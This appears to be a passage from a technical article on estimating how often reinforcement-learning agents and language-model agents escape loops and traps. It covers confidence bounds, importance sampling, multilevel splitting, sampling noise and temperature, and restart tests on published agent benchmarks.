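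The estimated probability of escape by step 1,000 is 120/200 = 60%. If the 200 runs are independent, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is about 53% to 67%. Greenwood's formula extends this calculation to survival curves with interrupted runs. In the example with the computer failure, it gives a 95% interval of 31% to 49% for the share still inside, compared with 33% to 47% for the full data.

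The standard-error formula breaks down when no run escapes, because it gives a margin of zero. The tester can instead find the largest escape probability p that would still produce 200 failures in a row 5% of the time:

(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1.5%.

If none of 200 runs escapes by step 1,000, the probability of escaping by then is at most about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. For n runs, the limit is roughly 3/n. Likewise, if all 200 runs escape, up to 1.5% of restarts might still get stuck.

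This limit does not apply to later steps. If the escape rate were constant, 200,000 steps without an escape would put the rate at no more than about 0.000015 per step and the mean escape time at no less than about 67,000 steps. But if a timer opens a door at step 1,500, all 200 runs may leave soon afterwards, and the calculated minimum would be more than 40 times too high.

### Why one starting state is not enough

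*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2018) separates the starting state, which the tester chooses, from all other randomness in a run. Repeated restarts from one state average over only that other randomness. Suppose 60% of the states in a region always lead out and 40% never do. Then 200 restarts from a single state will produce either 200 escapes or none. After 200 failures, the upper limit of 1.5% on the escape probability is correct for that state, but the escape probability for the region is 60%.

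Using a few starting states only partly solves the problem. If the starting state determines the outcome, ten runs from each of 20 states give only as much information about the region as one run from each. The 95% interval around an estimate of 60% would then run from about 39% to 81%. Unless new starting states are hard to obtain, it is better to use 200 different ones once each.

The tester also has to decide how to sample starting states. Runs started where ordinary episodes first enter the region show what happens to an episode that gets there. Starting instead from states where earlier runs were still inside at a time limit gives a lower escape probability, because those states come mostly from the parts that are hardest to leave.

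### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can estimate how often ordinary episodes end in a rare trap. Instead of drawing starting states from the ordinary distribution p, the tester draws them from a distribution q that favours suspicious states. Each starting state x gets a weight p(x)/q(x), and the estimate is the sum of the weights of the stuck runs divided by the total number of runs. This estimate is correct on average as long as q can produce every starting state that leads to the trap.

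Suppose a suspicious region contains 1% of ordinary starts, and the tester draws half of 1,000 starts from it. The weight is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for runs that start inside the region and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for those that start outside. If 50 of the runs from inside get stuck and none from outside do, the estimated fraction of ordinary episodes that get stuck is 50 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.001, with a standard error of about 0.00014. Ordinary sampling would need about 53,000 runs for the same precision.

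That standard error understates the uncertainty. A single stuck run from outside the region would add 1.98/1,000 to the estimate, tripling it. None of the 500 outside runs got stuck, but that result is consistent with 0.6% of outside starts leading to a trap, which would make the true frequency about seven times the estimate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes the same weakness for language models, where a sample of practical size can miss failures that the altered distribution rarely produces.

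Uesato and colleagues let a neural network choose the suspicious starts. It learns to predict the probability f(x) of failure from data on earlier, weaker versions of the agent, which fail more often. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Draw a start x from the ordinary distribution and keep it with probability √f(x). Otherwise draw again.
2. Run the agent from x. If it fails, add 1/√f(x) to a running total.
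3. Repeat for the planned number of runs and divide the total by that number.
4. Multiply by the average of √f over a large ordinary sample of starts, which requires no further runs.

Weighting each start's ordinary frequency by the square root of f, its estimated probability of failure, provably gives the smallest variance if f is exact. A start that always fails should therefore be sampled ten times as often, relative to its ordinary frequency, as one that fails once in a hundred runs.

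They tested the method on a simulated car, where failure meant hitting a wall, and on a humanoid, where it meant falling. To get within a factor of 3 of the true failure probability with 95% confidence, the method needed 750 runs instead of 11,000 for the car, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. After 300,000 episodes of training, one humanoid agent failed only once in 110,000 episodes.

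The same procedure would work for traps if a run counts as a failure when it doesn't reach the target set within the horizon. However, it relies on weaker versions of the agent failing in similar ways, which may be less true of loops than of falls. In Nasir and Zenati's grid with the U-shaped obstacle, no restart escaped at episode 750, but most did at episode 1,200.

More recently, *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to a learned walking policy for a simulated four-legged robot. It oversampled bumps and hollows that a risk model rated as dangerous. A run fails if the robot falls, collides hard, slows almost to a stop or doesn't finish the course in 30 steps, so the failure rate includes failures other than traps. The paper estimates this rate at 3.58 in 10,000, from about 120,000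 runs. Importance sampling produced at least 681 failures, compared with the roughly 43 expected from ordinary sampling in that many runs. The 681 counts only the failed runs in which an improved policy succeeded.

In this experiment the sampler changes the terrain at every step, so the weight of a run is the product of its weights at each step, and these products can become extremely uneven. If each step's weight is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, 120,000 runs of 30 steps are only as informative as about 150 equally weighted runs, and with 1,000 steps the method is unusable. He and colleagues reduce the problem by returning to uniform sampling when the accumulated weight reaches a set limit. In a separate test, their 50 trials on a real robot arm were as informative as about 12 equally weighted ones. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent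 Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) addresses long runs by learning a sampling distribution that depends on the current state. On four simulated systems, its estimates were more accurate than those of ordinary sampling and earlier importance-sampling methods.

How much importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed also depends on how concentrated the failures are. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested language models on variations of school maths problems. In the best case, importance sampling needed 156 times fewer answers than uniform sampling, and 81% of that model's failures on that problem shared a single input value. In another case, the reduction was less than fourfold. They reported only cases with enough observed failures, so the results don't show how the method performs when failures are too rare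 to find.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare escape into several more likely stages. It suits the 80 runs that were still inside at step 1,000. If the tester wants the probability that such a run escapes within another 1,000 steps, the procedure is:

1. Choose a function that measures progress towards the exit, and set several levels of it, the last being the exit itself.
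2. Start a fixed number of runs from the saved states of the 80 runs. Stop each one when it reaches the first level or runs out of steps.
3. For every run that reaches the level, save the complete simulator state and the number of steps used.
4. Start the same number of runs from random choices among these saved states, with new random numbers, and continue to the next level.
5. Repeat up to the exit and multiply the shares of runs that succeeded at each stage.

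Here is an example with 1,000 runs per stage.

| Stage | Runs that succeed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Start to level 1 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Level 1 to level 2 | 80 | 0.08 |
| Level 2 to level 3 | 50 | 0.05 |
| Level 3 to the exit | 125 | 0.125 |

The escape probability is 0.1 × 0.08 × 0.05 × 0.125 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. With 4,000 ordinary runs, the tester would have an 82% chance of seeing no escapes. If the stages were independent, the standard error would be about 22% of the estimate, a precision that would take about 430,000 ordinary runs. The true error is larger because many later runs share ancestors.

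If the chance of escape stayed at 1 in 20,000 for every further 1,000 steps, the 80 remaining runs would take about 20 million steps on average to escape. The mean for all 200 restarts would be about 8 million steps, although 60% of them escape within 200. In such a case, the survival curve is far more informative than the mean.

Splitting needs randomness in the policy or the environment, since otherwise every run continued from a saved state would be identical. It also needs a measure of partial progress. Uesato and colleagues had only a signal of whether the agent had failed, so they rejected classical methods of this kind.

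A poor measure of progress can be worse than none. Suppose the tester uses straight-line distance to the exit, and a U-shaped wall stands in the way. The runs that get closest are mostly pressed against the wall, and the method copies them while discarding runs that have started to go round it. If 10% of runs reach the first level, 1 in 1,000 of those is on the way out, and each run on the way out has a 50% chance of escaping, the true escape probability is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.00005. The estimates average to this value over many repetitions, but individual estimates are almost always wrong. If 100 runs reach the first level, there is a 90% chance that none of them is on the way out, and the estimate is then 0. In most of the remaining cases, one run is on the way out and the estimate is about ten times too high.

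*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) found this sort of problem in a simple physical model. The choice of progress measure hardly mattered when there was one path to the target, but with two paths, one of the measures gave poor estimates when there were too few runs. A bad measure can also distort the escape times. In *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models* (2014), the choice of measure strongly affected the calculated duration of successful runs. The best measure was the probability of reaching the target before returning to the start, which is close to the quantity the tester is trying to estimate.

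If the levels are too far apart, no run may reach the next one, and the estimate is then 0. Adaptive versions avoid this by setting each level during the test so that a fixed fraction of runs, such as the best tenth, reaches it. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) uses such a version to test driving policies. Setting the levels this way does not correct a measure that ranks the runs wrongly.

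The recent results come from a simpler problem than escape. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated the probability that a small language model would choose a particular next word or word fragment, with true values between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Importance sampling over input texts often found no text that triggered the choice and returned 0. Splitting applied to the model's internal activations gave fewer zeros. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, splitting also beat the strongest earlier method on two of three models and nearly tied it on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate.

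A tester can catch many bad splitting results by repeating the whole procedure several times and then trying a different measure of progress. Tracing the successful runs back to the first level also helps. If all 125 escapes in the table descend from one saved state, they are closer to one independent observation than to 125.

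## How randomness changes escape

An escape rate applies to a policy only at a particular level of noise, because adding or removing randomness in the policy's actions can greatly change how long it takes to escape the same trap. This matters because testers often add noise for other reasons, and because users can adjust the noise in some systems, including language models.

### One random action or two

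Suppose the agent is in a cell with four possible actions. The action the policy rates highest runs into a wall, which leaves the agent where it is, and one of the other three would take it out of the cell. A greedy policy always picks the highest-rated action, so it never leaves. An ε-greedy policy instead picks one of the four actions uniformly at random with probability ε at each step. A quarter of these random actions take the agent out, so it escapes with probability ε/4 per step, and the mean escape time is 4/ε steps.

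Suppose instead that the agent needs two such actions in a row, because the first takes it only to a neighbouring cell, from which the policy leads straight back. Let p = ε/4, let t be the mean escape time from the loop and u the mean from the neighbouring cell. Then t = 1 + pu + (1 − p)t and u = 1 + (1 − p)t, which gives

t = (1 + p)/p².

| Random actions | One exit action needed | Two in a row needed |
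|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 steps | 6,480 steps |
| 1% | 400 steps | 160,400 steps |
| 0.1% | 4,000 steps | 16,004,000 steps |
| none | never | never |

With a horizon of 1,000 steps, nearly every restart from the first trap escapes at 5% noise, about 22% escape at 0.1%, and none escape without noise. Each escape ratio is correct only for its noise level, so a ratio reported without that level means very little.

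If the agent needs k random actions in a row to escape, the mean escape time is roughly (4/ε)ᵏ. A tester can estimate k by halving ε. If the escape time doubles, one random action is enough to leave, and if it quadruples, the agent needs two. But extrapolating to lower noise is risky, because a trap can have several exits, and the one most runs use at ε = 5% may not be the one they use at 0.1%.

### Kramers' law

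Physicists have a similar law for a small particle in a thick liquid. The particle rolls down into a valley and would stay there, but random pushes from the liquid sometimes carry it over a pass into the next valley. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews the result for the mean escape time:

mean escape time ≈ C × e^(H/D)

Here H is the height of the lowest pass above the valley floor (the barrier), D is the strength of the noise, and C depends on how sharply the landscape curves at the floor and at the pass. The exponential factor alone is called Arrhenius' law and comes from the study of chemical reactions. Kramers' law adds the formula for C. If H/D is 10, the exponential factor is about 22,000, and halving D raises it to about 485 million.

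In the random-action example, the escape time grows only as a power of 1/ε. A single random action can be any action, even one the policy rates very poorly, whereas Kramers' particle needs many small pushes that happen to go in the same direction.

The law describes the limit of weak noise, so D must be small compared with H. It also requires that the pushes at one moment be independent of those at the next (white noise) and that the particle move downhill on a fixed landscape. A trained policy and its environment rarely meet this last condition, since a closed loop can also cycle. For such systems, a theory due to Wentzell and Freidlin replaces H with a "quasipotential", which measures the least effort needed to push the system out against its own motion. This gives the exponent, but Berglund knew of no rigorous calculation of C this way. *Chaotic Kramers' Law* (2025) states a version of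 the full formula for systems without a landscape and extends the law from random to chaotic pushes.

Where the law applies, escape times become exponentially distributed as the noise falls, so a tester can use the constant-rate estimate from the previous section. Escapes also tend to concentrate at one point.

Because C differs between traps, the trap that takes longer to escape at one noise level can be the quicker one to escape at another. Suppose trap A has a barrier of 5 and C = 100, while trap B has a barrier of 6 and C = 10. Smaller curvatures make C larger, so A could be a wide, flat valley with a low rim and B a narrow, steep one with a higher rim. At D = 0.8, the mean escape time is about 52,000 for A and 18,000 for B. At D = 0.3, it is about 1.7 billion for A and 4.9 billion for B. A tester who ranks the traps at D = 0.8, where runs are shorter, would therefore fix A first, even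 though B is the worse trap if the policy will run at D = 0.3.

### Noise in Atari tests

Atari games were for years the standard test for reinforcement learning, and researchers added several kinds of noise to them, mainly because they were worried about memorization. The emulator is deterministic, so an agent can reach high scores by memorizing a sequence of actions and ignoring the screen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes an algorithm that does this, called the Brute.

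One remedy was to vary the start. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) began games with a random number of "do nothing" actions, and also used 100 starting points per game from a human professional's play. Varied starts can expose traps because the game is still deterministic afterward, so nothing frees an agent that gets stuck.

Random actions can free a trapped agent. *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) speculates that ε-greedy action selection did little for exploration in its experiments and mainly added jitter, which kept agents from looping or repeating useless actions. Outside Atari, *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested its trained policy with ε = 0.05, partly to keep the agent from getting stuck in a state forever.

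Such a test can hide a trap almost completely. If an agent falls into the one-action trap once in a 10,000-step episode, at 5% noise it loses about 80 steps, less than 1% of the episode, so its score hardly changes. Without noise, the same policy loses every remaining step after it enters the trap. The number of available actions also affects escape time. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) lets the agent use all 18 of the console's actions, where many earlier studies allowed only those that have an effect in the game. If only one of the 18 leads out of the trap, the mean escape time at 5% noise is 360 steps.

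*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* proposed "sticky actions" as the standard. With sticky actions, the game has a fixed chance at each step of ignoring the agent's choice and repeating its previous action. *First return, then explore* (2020) and the 2019 benchmark study both use a 25% chance. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework, turns sticky actions on by default. In its tests, they usually lowered scores but in some cases seemed to raise them.

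The effect of sticky actions on traps depends on the shape of the loop. They never free an agent that keeps walking into a wall, because the action they repeat is the one that walks into the wall. In the loop between C1 and C2 in the twelve-cell grid, the agent moves right, then left, so repeating "right" in C2 takes it to C3. A second repeat takes it to C4, from which the policy leads to the goal. With a 25% chance of repeating the last executed action, a run from C1 leaves the basin after 44 steps on average. By comparison, 5% random actions free the agent from either trap in about 80 steps.

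Noise can also cause failures the greedy policy would never have, for example by pushing an agent off a ledge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that evaluation details such as sticky actions and how episodes start can change reported scores, and that some benchmarks test the policy greedily while others use a small ε.

*Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (2022) trains policies for planning problems. It notes that noise helps to avoid cycles but "blurs the results", so it tests the purely greedy policy and then the same policy with a rule against returning to any visited state. If only the second version solves a problem, the greedy policy either cycled or wasted too many steps revisiting states. A tester can compare the two to learn how much of the failure comes from loops, without having to choose a noise level.

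### Reasoning models that repeat themselves

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the software turns the logits into probabilities proportional to e^(logit/T), where T is the temperature. As T approaches 0, the model becomes a greedy policy, which always picks the token with the highest score. At higher T, it picks lower-ranked tokens more often. The model's state is the whole text so far, so it never returns to the same state, but it can repeat the same passage until it reaches its length limit.

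*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, using problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics contest. A response counted as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 consecutive tokens at least 20 times. At temperature zero, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose answers it had learned to imitate, looped in 4%. The small model looped more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

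The criterion is easy to apply, but it doesn't measure escape, since a response that repeats a passage 20 times and then moves on still meets it. It can also miss a model that keeps making the same point in new words.

In one case, Pipis and colleagues ran something very close to a restart test. They took the small model's text up to the point just before its final loop and had the larger model continue it, also at temperature zero. The larger model did not get stuck and made substantial progress. This single example suggests that escape was still possible from that point and that the small model failed to escape.

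All the models they tested looped less as the temperature rose. To find out whether raising the temperature solves the underlying problem, they trained a small model on an artificial task. The model has to walk through a graph from a start node to a central node, choose one of five paths and follow it to the goal. In one version, the training examples take the correct path from the central node with probability 0.5, take a wrong path with probability 0.2, and return to the start with probability 0.3.

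A model that has learned these probabilities perfectly picks the correct path at temperature zero, because that path has the highest probability, 0.5. But the correct path is hard to identify, and a model that can't distinguish the five paths gives each one a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14. Going back to the start still has probability 0.3, so it becomes the most likely choice, and at temperature zero the model goes back and forth forever. At temperature 1 it leaves, but it picks the correct path on only about 14% of its visits to the centre, compared with 50% for the perfect model. The trained model's answers averaged 67.4 in length, about 2.7 times the perfect model's average of 24.6. Within the same length limit, the trained model reached the goal in about 72% of cases, while the perfect model nearly always did.

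Raising the temperature worked much better in a second task, where the correct behaviour was to choose among the five paths at random. The model had learned almost the right probabilities, but its small errors favoured the same paths on every visit. It succeeded in 44% of cases at temperature zero and in about 99% at every positive temperature tested. At temperature 1, its answers were as short as a perfect learner's. Adding noise is therefore a reasonable fix when the policy's top two choices are nearly tied, but a poor one when its estimate of which action makes progress is badly wrong. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) adds that a higher temperature often makes reasoning less accurate, which limits how much noise a user can add.

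### The barrier around a repetition loop

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, works out the escape probability exactly. The paper is a new preprint by a single author, who used an AI assistant to help write and run the experiments. The derivation is short enough to check by hand, however. As long as the model stays in a loop, the text is fixed, and so are the logits at each step. Let Δ be the gap between the logit of the loop's next token and that of a rival token. The probability of staying in the loop at step i is

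pᵢ = 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−Δ/T)),

where the sum runs over all rivals. For a loop of k tokens, the probability of leaving during one cycle is

r = 1 − p₁p₂…pₖ.

At low temperature, r depends mostly on the smallest gap and is approximately m × e^(−Δ/T), where Δ is now that smallest gap and m is the number of rivals that share it. This is Arrhenius' law with the logit gap as the barrier and the temperature as the noise. It follows directly from how the software turns logits into probabilities, so it doesn't require small pushes or a landscape.

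Suppose only one other token matters and its logit is 2 below the loop token's. If the gap stays the same, a model sampling at temperature T leaves the loop after 1 + e^(2/T) cycles on average. That is about 8 cycles at T = 1, 56 at T = 0.5 and 2,982 at T = 0.25.

Farid tested this on GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, two small and fairly old models. At temperature zero, 37 of 40 prompts ended in a loop in each model. A single run at temperature zero supplies all the logits, so Farid could calculate the escape probability at any temperature without sampling. The slope of these probabilities against 1/T matched the measured gap to within about 6–7% in the median loop. This agreement is weak evidence, because both numbers come from the same logits and the law follows from algebra. A stronger test compared the calculated probabilities of staying in the loop with the results of 128 sampled continuations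 per case. They differed by at most 0.07, within the expected sampling error.

The barrier grows while the model is in the loop. In GPT-2, the median of the smallest gap rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. If only one other token competed at T = 0.5, the chance of leaving per cycle would fall from 33% to 0.9% and then to 0.07%. The real chances are higher because many other tokens compete at that temperature. A restart test therefore has to include the full text, with every repetition, because keeping only the last copy or two of the repeated sentence will make the loop look much easier to leave than it is.

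In most of the loops Farid measured, the gap levelled off after several cycles. If it stays level, every loop eventually ends at any temperature above zero, but this may take far more tokens than the model's length limit allows. If the gap kept growing at a steady rate, some runs would stay in the loop forever at any temperature. For GPT-2, the temperature at which half the runs are still in the loop was 0.67 after one cycle and 0.40 after 1,024.

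Larger models had higher barriers. The temperature at which half the runs were still looping after 16 cycles rose from 0.43 in the 70-million-parameter version of Pythia to 0.64 in the 1-billion-parameter version. Farid measured how hard a loop is to leave once the model is in it, whereas Pipis and colleagues counted how often responses loop and found that larger models loop less. The two findings are compatible because a model can have fewer traps that are each harder to leave.

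Farid also built three controllers that adjust the sampling automatically. The first raises the temperature when it detects a loop. In GPT-2 at T = 0.3, it cut the share of texts that ended in a loop from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still repetitive. The second deletes the loop and continues from the point where it began. It removed every exact loop at T = 0.5, but 91% of the texts were still repetitive. The third adjusts the temperature after every token. Depending on the version, 21% to 83% of its texts were coherent, compared with 82% at a fixed temperature of 0.8. Farid argues that the trap is in the text already written, and the controllers change only the noise. The first two controllers usually reach a target set defined as "no exact loop" but rarely reach one defined as "coherent text".

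### When the software removes the noise

Farid assumes that the software can pick any token. Many systems use top-p sampling instead, which keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough to reach a total probability of, say, 0.9. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, point out that if the loop's next token alone has a probability of at least 0.9, it is the only one left. The escape probability at that step is then zero, even at a nonzero temperature. If this happens at every step of a loop, the model can't get out. They repeated short passages up to 200 times in the input of 11 open models. Depending on the model, 71% to 100% of the passages were locked in this way through the last ten repetitions they measured. None were locked when the software could pick any token.

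Allowing every token gives escape a nonzero probability, but this may not help much in practice, because a tiny probability produces much the same censored runs as zero. Chen and Wang had the model Qwen3-4B write 360 structured texts, such as tables and lists, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. With its recommended settings, which include a temperature of 0.6 and top-p sampling, 59 texts looped until the limit. At the same temperature with every token allowed, 53 still did. At a temperature of 1, the number fell to 24.

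Another approach is to lower the logits of tokens that would continue a repetition. A fixed penalty can fail because the repeated tokens may keep becoming more likely until the penalty is too small to stop the loop. Chen and Wang therefore use a penalty that grows exponentially with the number of repetitions. When they added it to an existing penalty called DRY, the number of texts that looped until they reached the length limit fell from 150 to 0 out of 1,800.

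But leaving the loop doesn't make the text good, as Farid's controllers also showed. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026), DRY cut the share of looping texts at T = 1 from 95–100% to 27–38%, but their judged quality changed by at most 0.2 points. The same paper tested a rule that always keeps the top two tokens available, so that sampling can always leave the loop. At T = 1 the rule had almost no effect, because a second token with a probability of one in a million is almost never picked. At T = 2, combined with a strict limit on other unlikely tokens, it cut final loops from 75% to 2% without lowering quality.

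### Wrong observations and fewer loops

Noise can also enter through the agent's observations. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, gave language models a "lockbox", a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts, some of which can block others. The agent moves one part at a time, sees the result and has 20 moves to unlock the target part. With a real robot and OpenAI's o1 model, the agent solved the puzzle in 80% of trials with either ordinary camera images or an exact description of the parts. It needed 11 moves with the images and 15 with the description, even though it misread the images far more often. With ten trials per condition, the difference in moves could be due to chance.

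They then simulated the puzzle with GPT-4o and sometimes told the model the opposite of what its move had done. With correct reports, it succeeded in 7 of 30 trials. When 40% of the reports were wrong, it succeeded in 20 of 30, but performance fell again above that level. Although 40% was the best of six noise levels, such a large gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

Zenkri and Brock suggest that the false reports broke up loops, in which the model repeats the same moves. They count a loop whenever a sequence of at least three moves occurs twice in a trial. About 80% of trials contained a loop when all reports were correct, and the figure was about 26% lower at 40% noise. Across the simulated trials, loops and success had a correlation of −0.69.

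This correlation could also arise because successful trials end early, while failed ones run for all 20 moves and so have more chances to repeat a sequence. Four parts allow only 64 sequences of three moves. By a rough calculation, an agent that moved parts at random would repeat a sequence in about three-quarters of 20-move trials, but in fewer than one in five 10-move trials. Failed trials could therefore contain more "loops" even if loops never caused a failure. The false reports might also have helped in some other way, for instance by making the model retry a part it had wrongly given up on.

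Because the experimenters controlled the noise, the trials are good evidence that it raised GPT-4o's success rate on this puzzle. They are much weaker evidence that it did so by breaking loops, which Zenkri and Brock call only a candidate explanation. A direct test would keep the reports correct, prevent the model from repeating a sequence of moves, and measure whether its success rate rises by a similar amount. Comparing only the first ten moves of each trial that lasted at least that long would remove the effect of trial length.

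## Escape tests for language-model agents and robots

The lockbox has only four moving parts, so a tester can put it back into any position and start again. Most tasks given to language-model agents are harder to reset. An agent that repairs software, for example, consists of a language model and a harness, a program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results as text. The agent's next action depends on the conversation so far, any notes it has saved, the files it has changed and the outside services it has contacted. A restart test has to restore all of these, which is sometimes impossible.

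### Resuming a stuck agent

A restart test for such an agent could go as follows:

1. Run the agent and save a checkpoint after each decision, with both its context (the text the model sees) and its environment.
2. When a loop detector reports that the agent is stuck, keep the latest checkpoint.
3. Make several copies of it and let the agent continue from each one, without hints, for a fixed number of steps.
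4. Count the copies that reach the target set and are still there some steps later.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues ran a similar test in *AgentRewind* (2026). Their agents worked on engineering tasks with several hidden requirements, and after each submission, the agent learned only the first requirement it had not met. A run counted as stuck when five submissions in a row failed on the same requirement. They took 50 stuck runs, copied the context and files, and let the agent continue. It completed the task in 4 of the 50 runs (8%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 19%). When the agent could instead return to an earlier checkpoint of its choice, with a note on what had gone wrong, it succeeded in 30%.

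The 8% is probably higher than a plain restart would give, because a prompt told the agent that it had failed repeatedly and asked for a different approach. Each stuck run also seems to have been continued only once per method, so it would take several continuations of each run to tell whether the four successes came from easy cases or from luck.

Repeating a test is useful even at temperature zero. Zhuang and colleagues ran 82 tasks three times under each of eight combinations of model and strategy, always with greedy decoding, and all three runs had the same outcome in only 75% of cases. These agents therefore need more than the single restart that is enough in a deterministic grid.

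Restoring only part of the state can be worse than restoring nothing. The full rewind system completed 87.8% of tasks, and agents that carried on without rewinding completed 62.2%. When the system rewound the conversation but not the files, it completed 43.9%, because the agent had to work with files containing changes that were missing from its conversation history. This is the same mistake as restarting LunarLander with six of its eight variables set to zero.

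The checkpoints in *AgentRewind* cover only the agent's working folder, so restoring one can't unsend an email or cancel an order with an outside service. A tester can replace such a service with a simulated one that has its own checkpoints, but the result depends on how closely the simulation matches the real service.

Some changes inside the folder also can't be undone without an earlier checkpoint. One task included six deliberately broken files that the agent had to leave unchanged. The agent ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote them. It later created new broken files, but their contents didn't match the originals, and the run ended with nine of ten requirements met. If no copy of the originals survived, no policy could have finished the task from there, and this was a trap in the strict sense used by Li and colleagues. Before blaming the agent for an escape ratio of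 zero, the tester therefore has to check that a solution still exists.

### What a loop detector gets wrong

A repeated state reveals a loop in the grid, but an agent's growing conversation never repeats exactly, so a detector needs a looser criterion. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) measures how varied the agent's tool calls are, using their entropy in a sliding window.

Suppose an agent's last 20 calls alternated between editing a file and running the tests. The entropy is 1 bit whether the agent fixed ten different bugs or made the same useless edit ten times. Comparing the results of the calls would distinguish these two cases, but not all cases. An agent that checks every minute whether a long job has finished is behaving correctly even though it gets the same answer each time. An agent can also appear to be exploring when it is trying the same failed idea with different commands.

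False alarms are easier to correct than missed loops. If a detector flags an agent that is working normally, the restarts will usually reach the target set and show that the agent isn't trapped, as they did for the "highways" in Nasir and Zenati's grid. But nobody tests a loop that the detector misses, so when restarts are easy to run, it makes sense to set the detector to flag too much.

### Going in circles on Wikipedia

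*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) presents a game whose environment is easy to restore. A language model starts on one Wikipedia page and has to reach another by following links, within 30 steps. At each step it sees the titles of the current and target pages, up to 50 links, and the pages it has already visited. The game uses a fixed copy of Wikipedia, limited to pages that can all reach one another. If a page has more than 50 links, the model sees the 50 closest to the target. There is therefore always a path to the target, though not always one short enough for the remaining steps.

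Easy games need at least three or four steps, medium games five or six, and hard games seven or eight. The analysis of loops uses three measures:

- loop frequency, the share of games in which the model visits any page more than once
- recovery rate, the share of those games that it still wins
- maximum visits, the highest number of visits to any single page in a game, averaged over games.

| Model | Games | Loop frequency | Recovery rate |
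|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | easy | 13% | 62% |
| Kimi K2 | medium | 73% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | medium | 73% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | hard | 86% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | hard | 92% | 12% |

The recovery rates of 12% and 10% were the best on hard games, and most models were near zero. The 12% for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from the paper's appendix, while the main text gives 1%. Only the appendix figure fits the overall result, because the model won 18 of 100 hard games and only 8 games had no loop, so at least 10 wins came from games with one. The newer Gemini 3.1 won 29% of hard games in the same paper, compared with 23% for Gemini 3, and later models may do better still.

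On easy games, Gemini 3 Pro often recovered from a loop and won. It looped in 26 of 200 games and lost about 10 of those. It lost 10 games in total, so games with loops account for nearly all its losses.

Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B looped equally often on medium games, but Kimi K2 recovered more often, about 32 times against 19. That difference is barely more than chance would usually produce. Ziomek and colleagues suggest that Kimi K2 is better at breaking out of loops, but recovery also requires finding the target in the remaining steps. If both models left half their loops, and one then reached the target 58% of the time and the other 34%, their recovery rates would be 29% and 17% even though they were equally good at leaving. To tell these explanations apart, a tester would have to count exits from loops separately from wins.

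The step limit affects recovery too. In one game, Gemini 3 went from the page "Parthenon" to "Athens" at step 9 and again at step 15. At step 26 it was back at "Parthenon", where it wrote that it was stuck in a loop, chose "Ephesus" instead, and won. With a limit of 25 steps, this game would have counted as a failure to recover. A loop that starts at step 28 has almost no chance of ending in a win. A restart test would copy the game at the first repeated page and give every copy the same number of further steps.

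Maximum visits also partly shows how long loops last. On hard games, it averaged 7.1 for GPT-5 Nano and 6.2 for Kimi K2. If pages don't link to themselves, seven visits to one page take at least 12 of the 30 steps. The measure is less useful for long loops, since an agent can complete a ten-page cycle only three times in a game.

Ziomek and colleagues describe high counts as "blind" looping, but when they read the reasoning of Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 in 36 games, they found that the models had explicitly noted the repeated page in nearly all the loops. The models often kept alternating between neighbouring pages anyway. At least for these two models, warning them about a loop may not help much.

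Across models, the success rate falls by about one percentage point for each percentage-point increase in loop frequency. Part of this relationship is inevitable because lost games, like the failed lockbox trials, run longer and so have more chances to contain a repeat.

### After the first mistake

An agent can also get stuck without repeating itself, by building on an early error. Rahman, Kim and colleagues studied this in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), using 2,518 runs from software engineering, computer use and data analysis in biology. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, judging each step by what the agent knew at the time, and a third person settled disagreements. Of the runs with a mistake, 69.5% never recovered, meaning they did not solve the task.

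People marked the mistakes and each task's own check determined the outcome, so this figure doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. Rahman and colleagues did use language models to classify the mistakes and to judge whether the agent ever acknowledged them. By that less certain measure, the agent never acknowledged its mistakes in 38.5% of runs.

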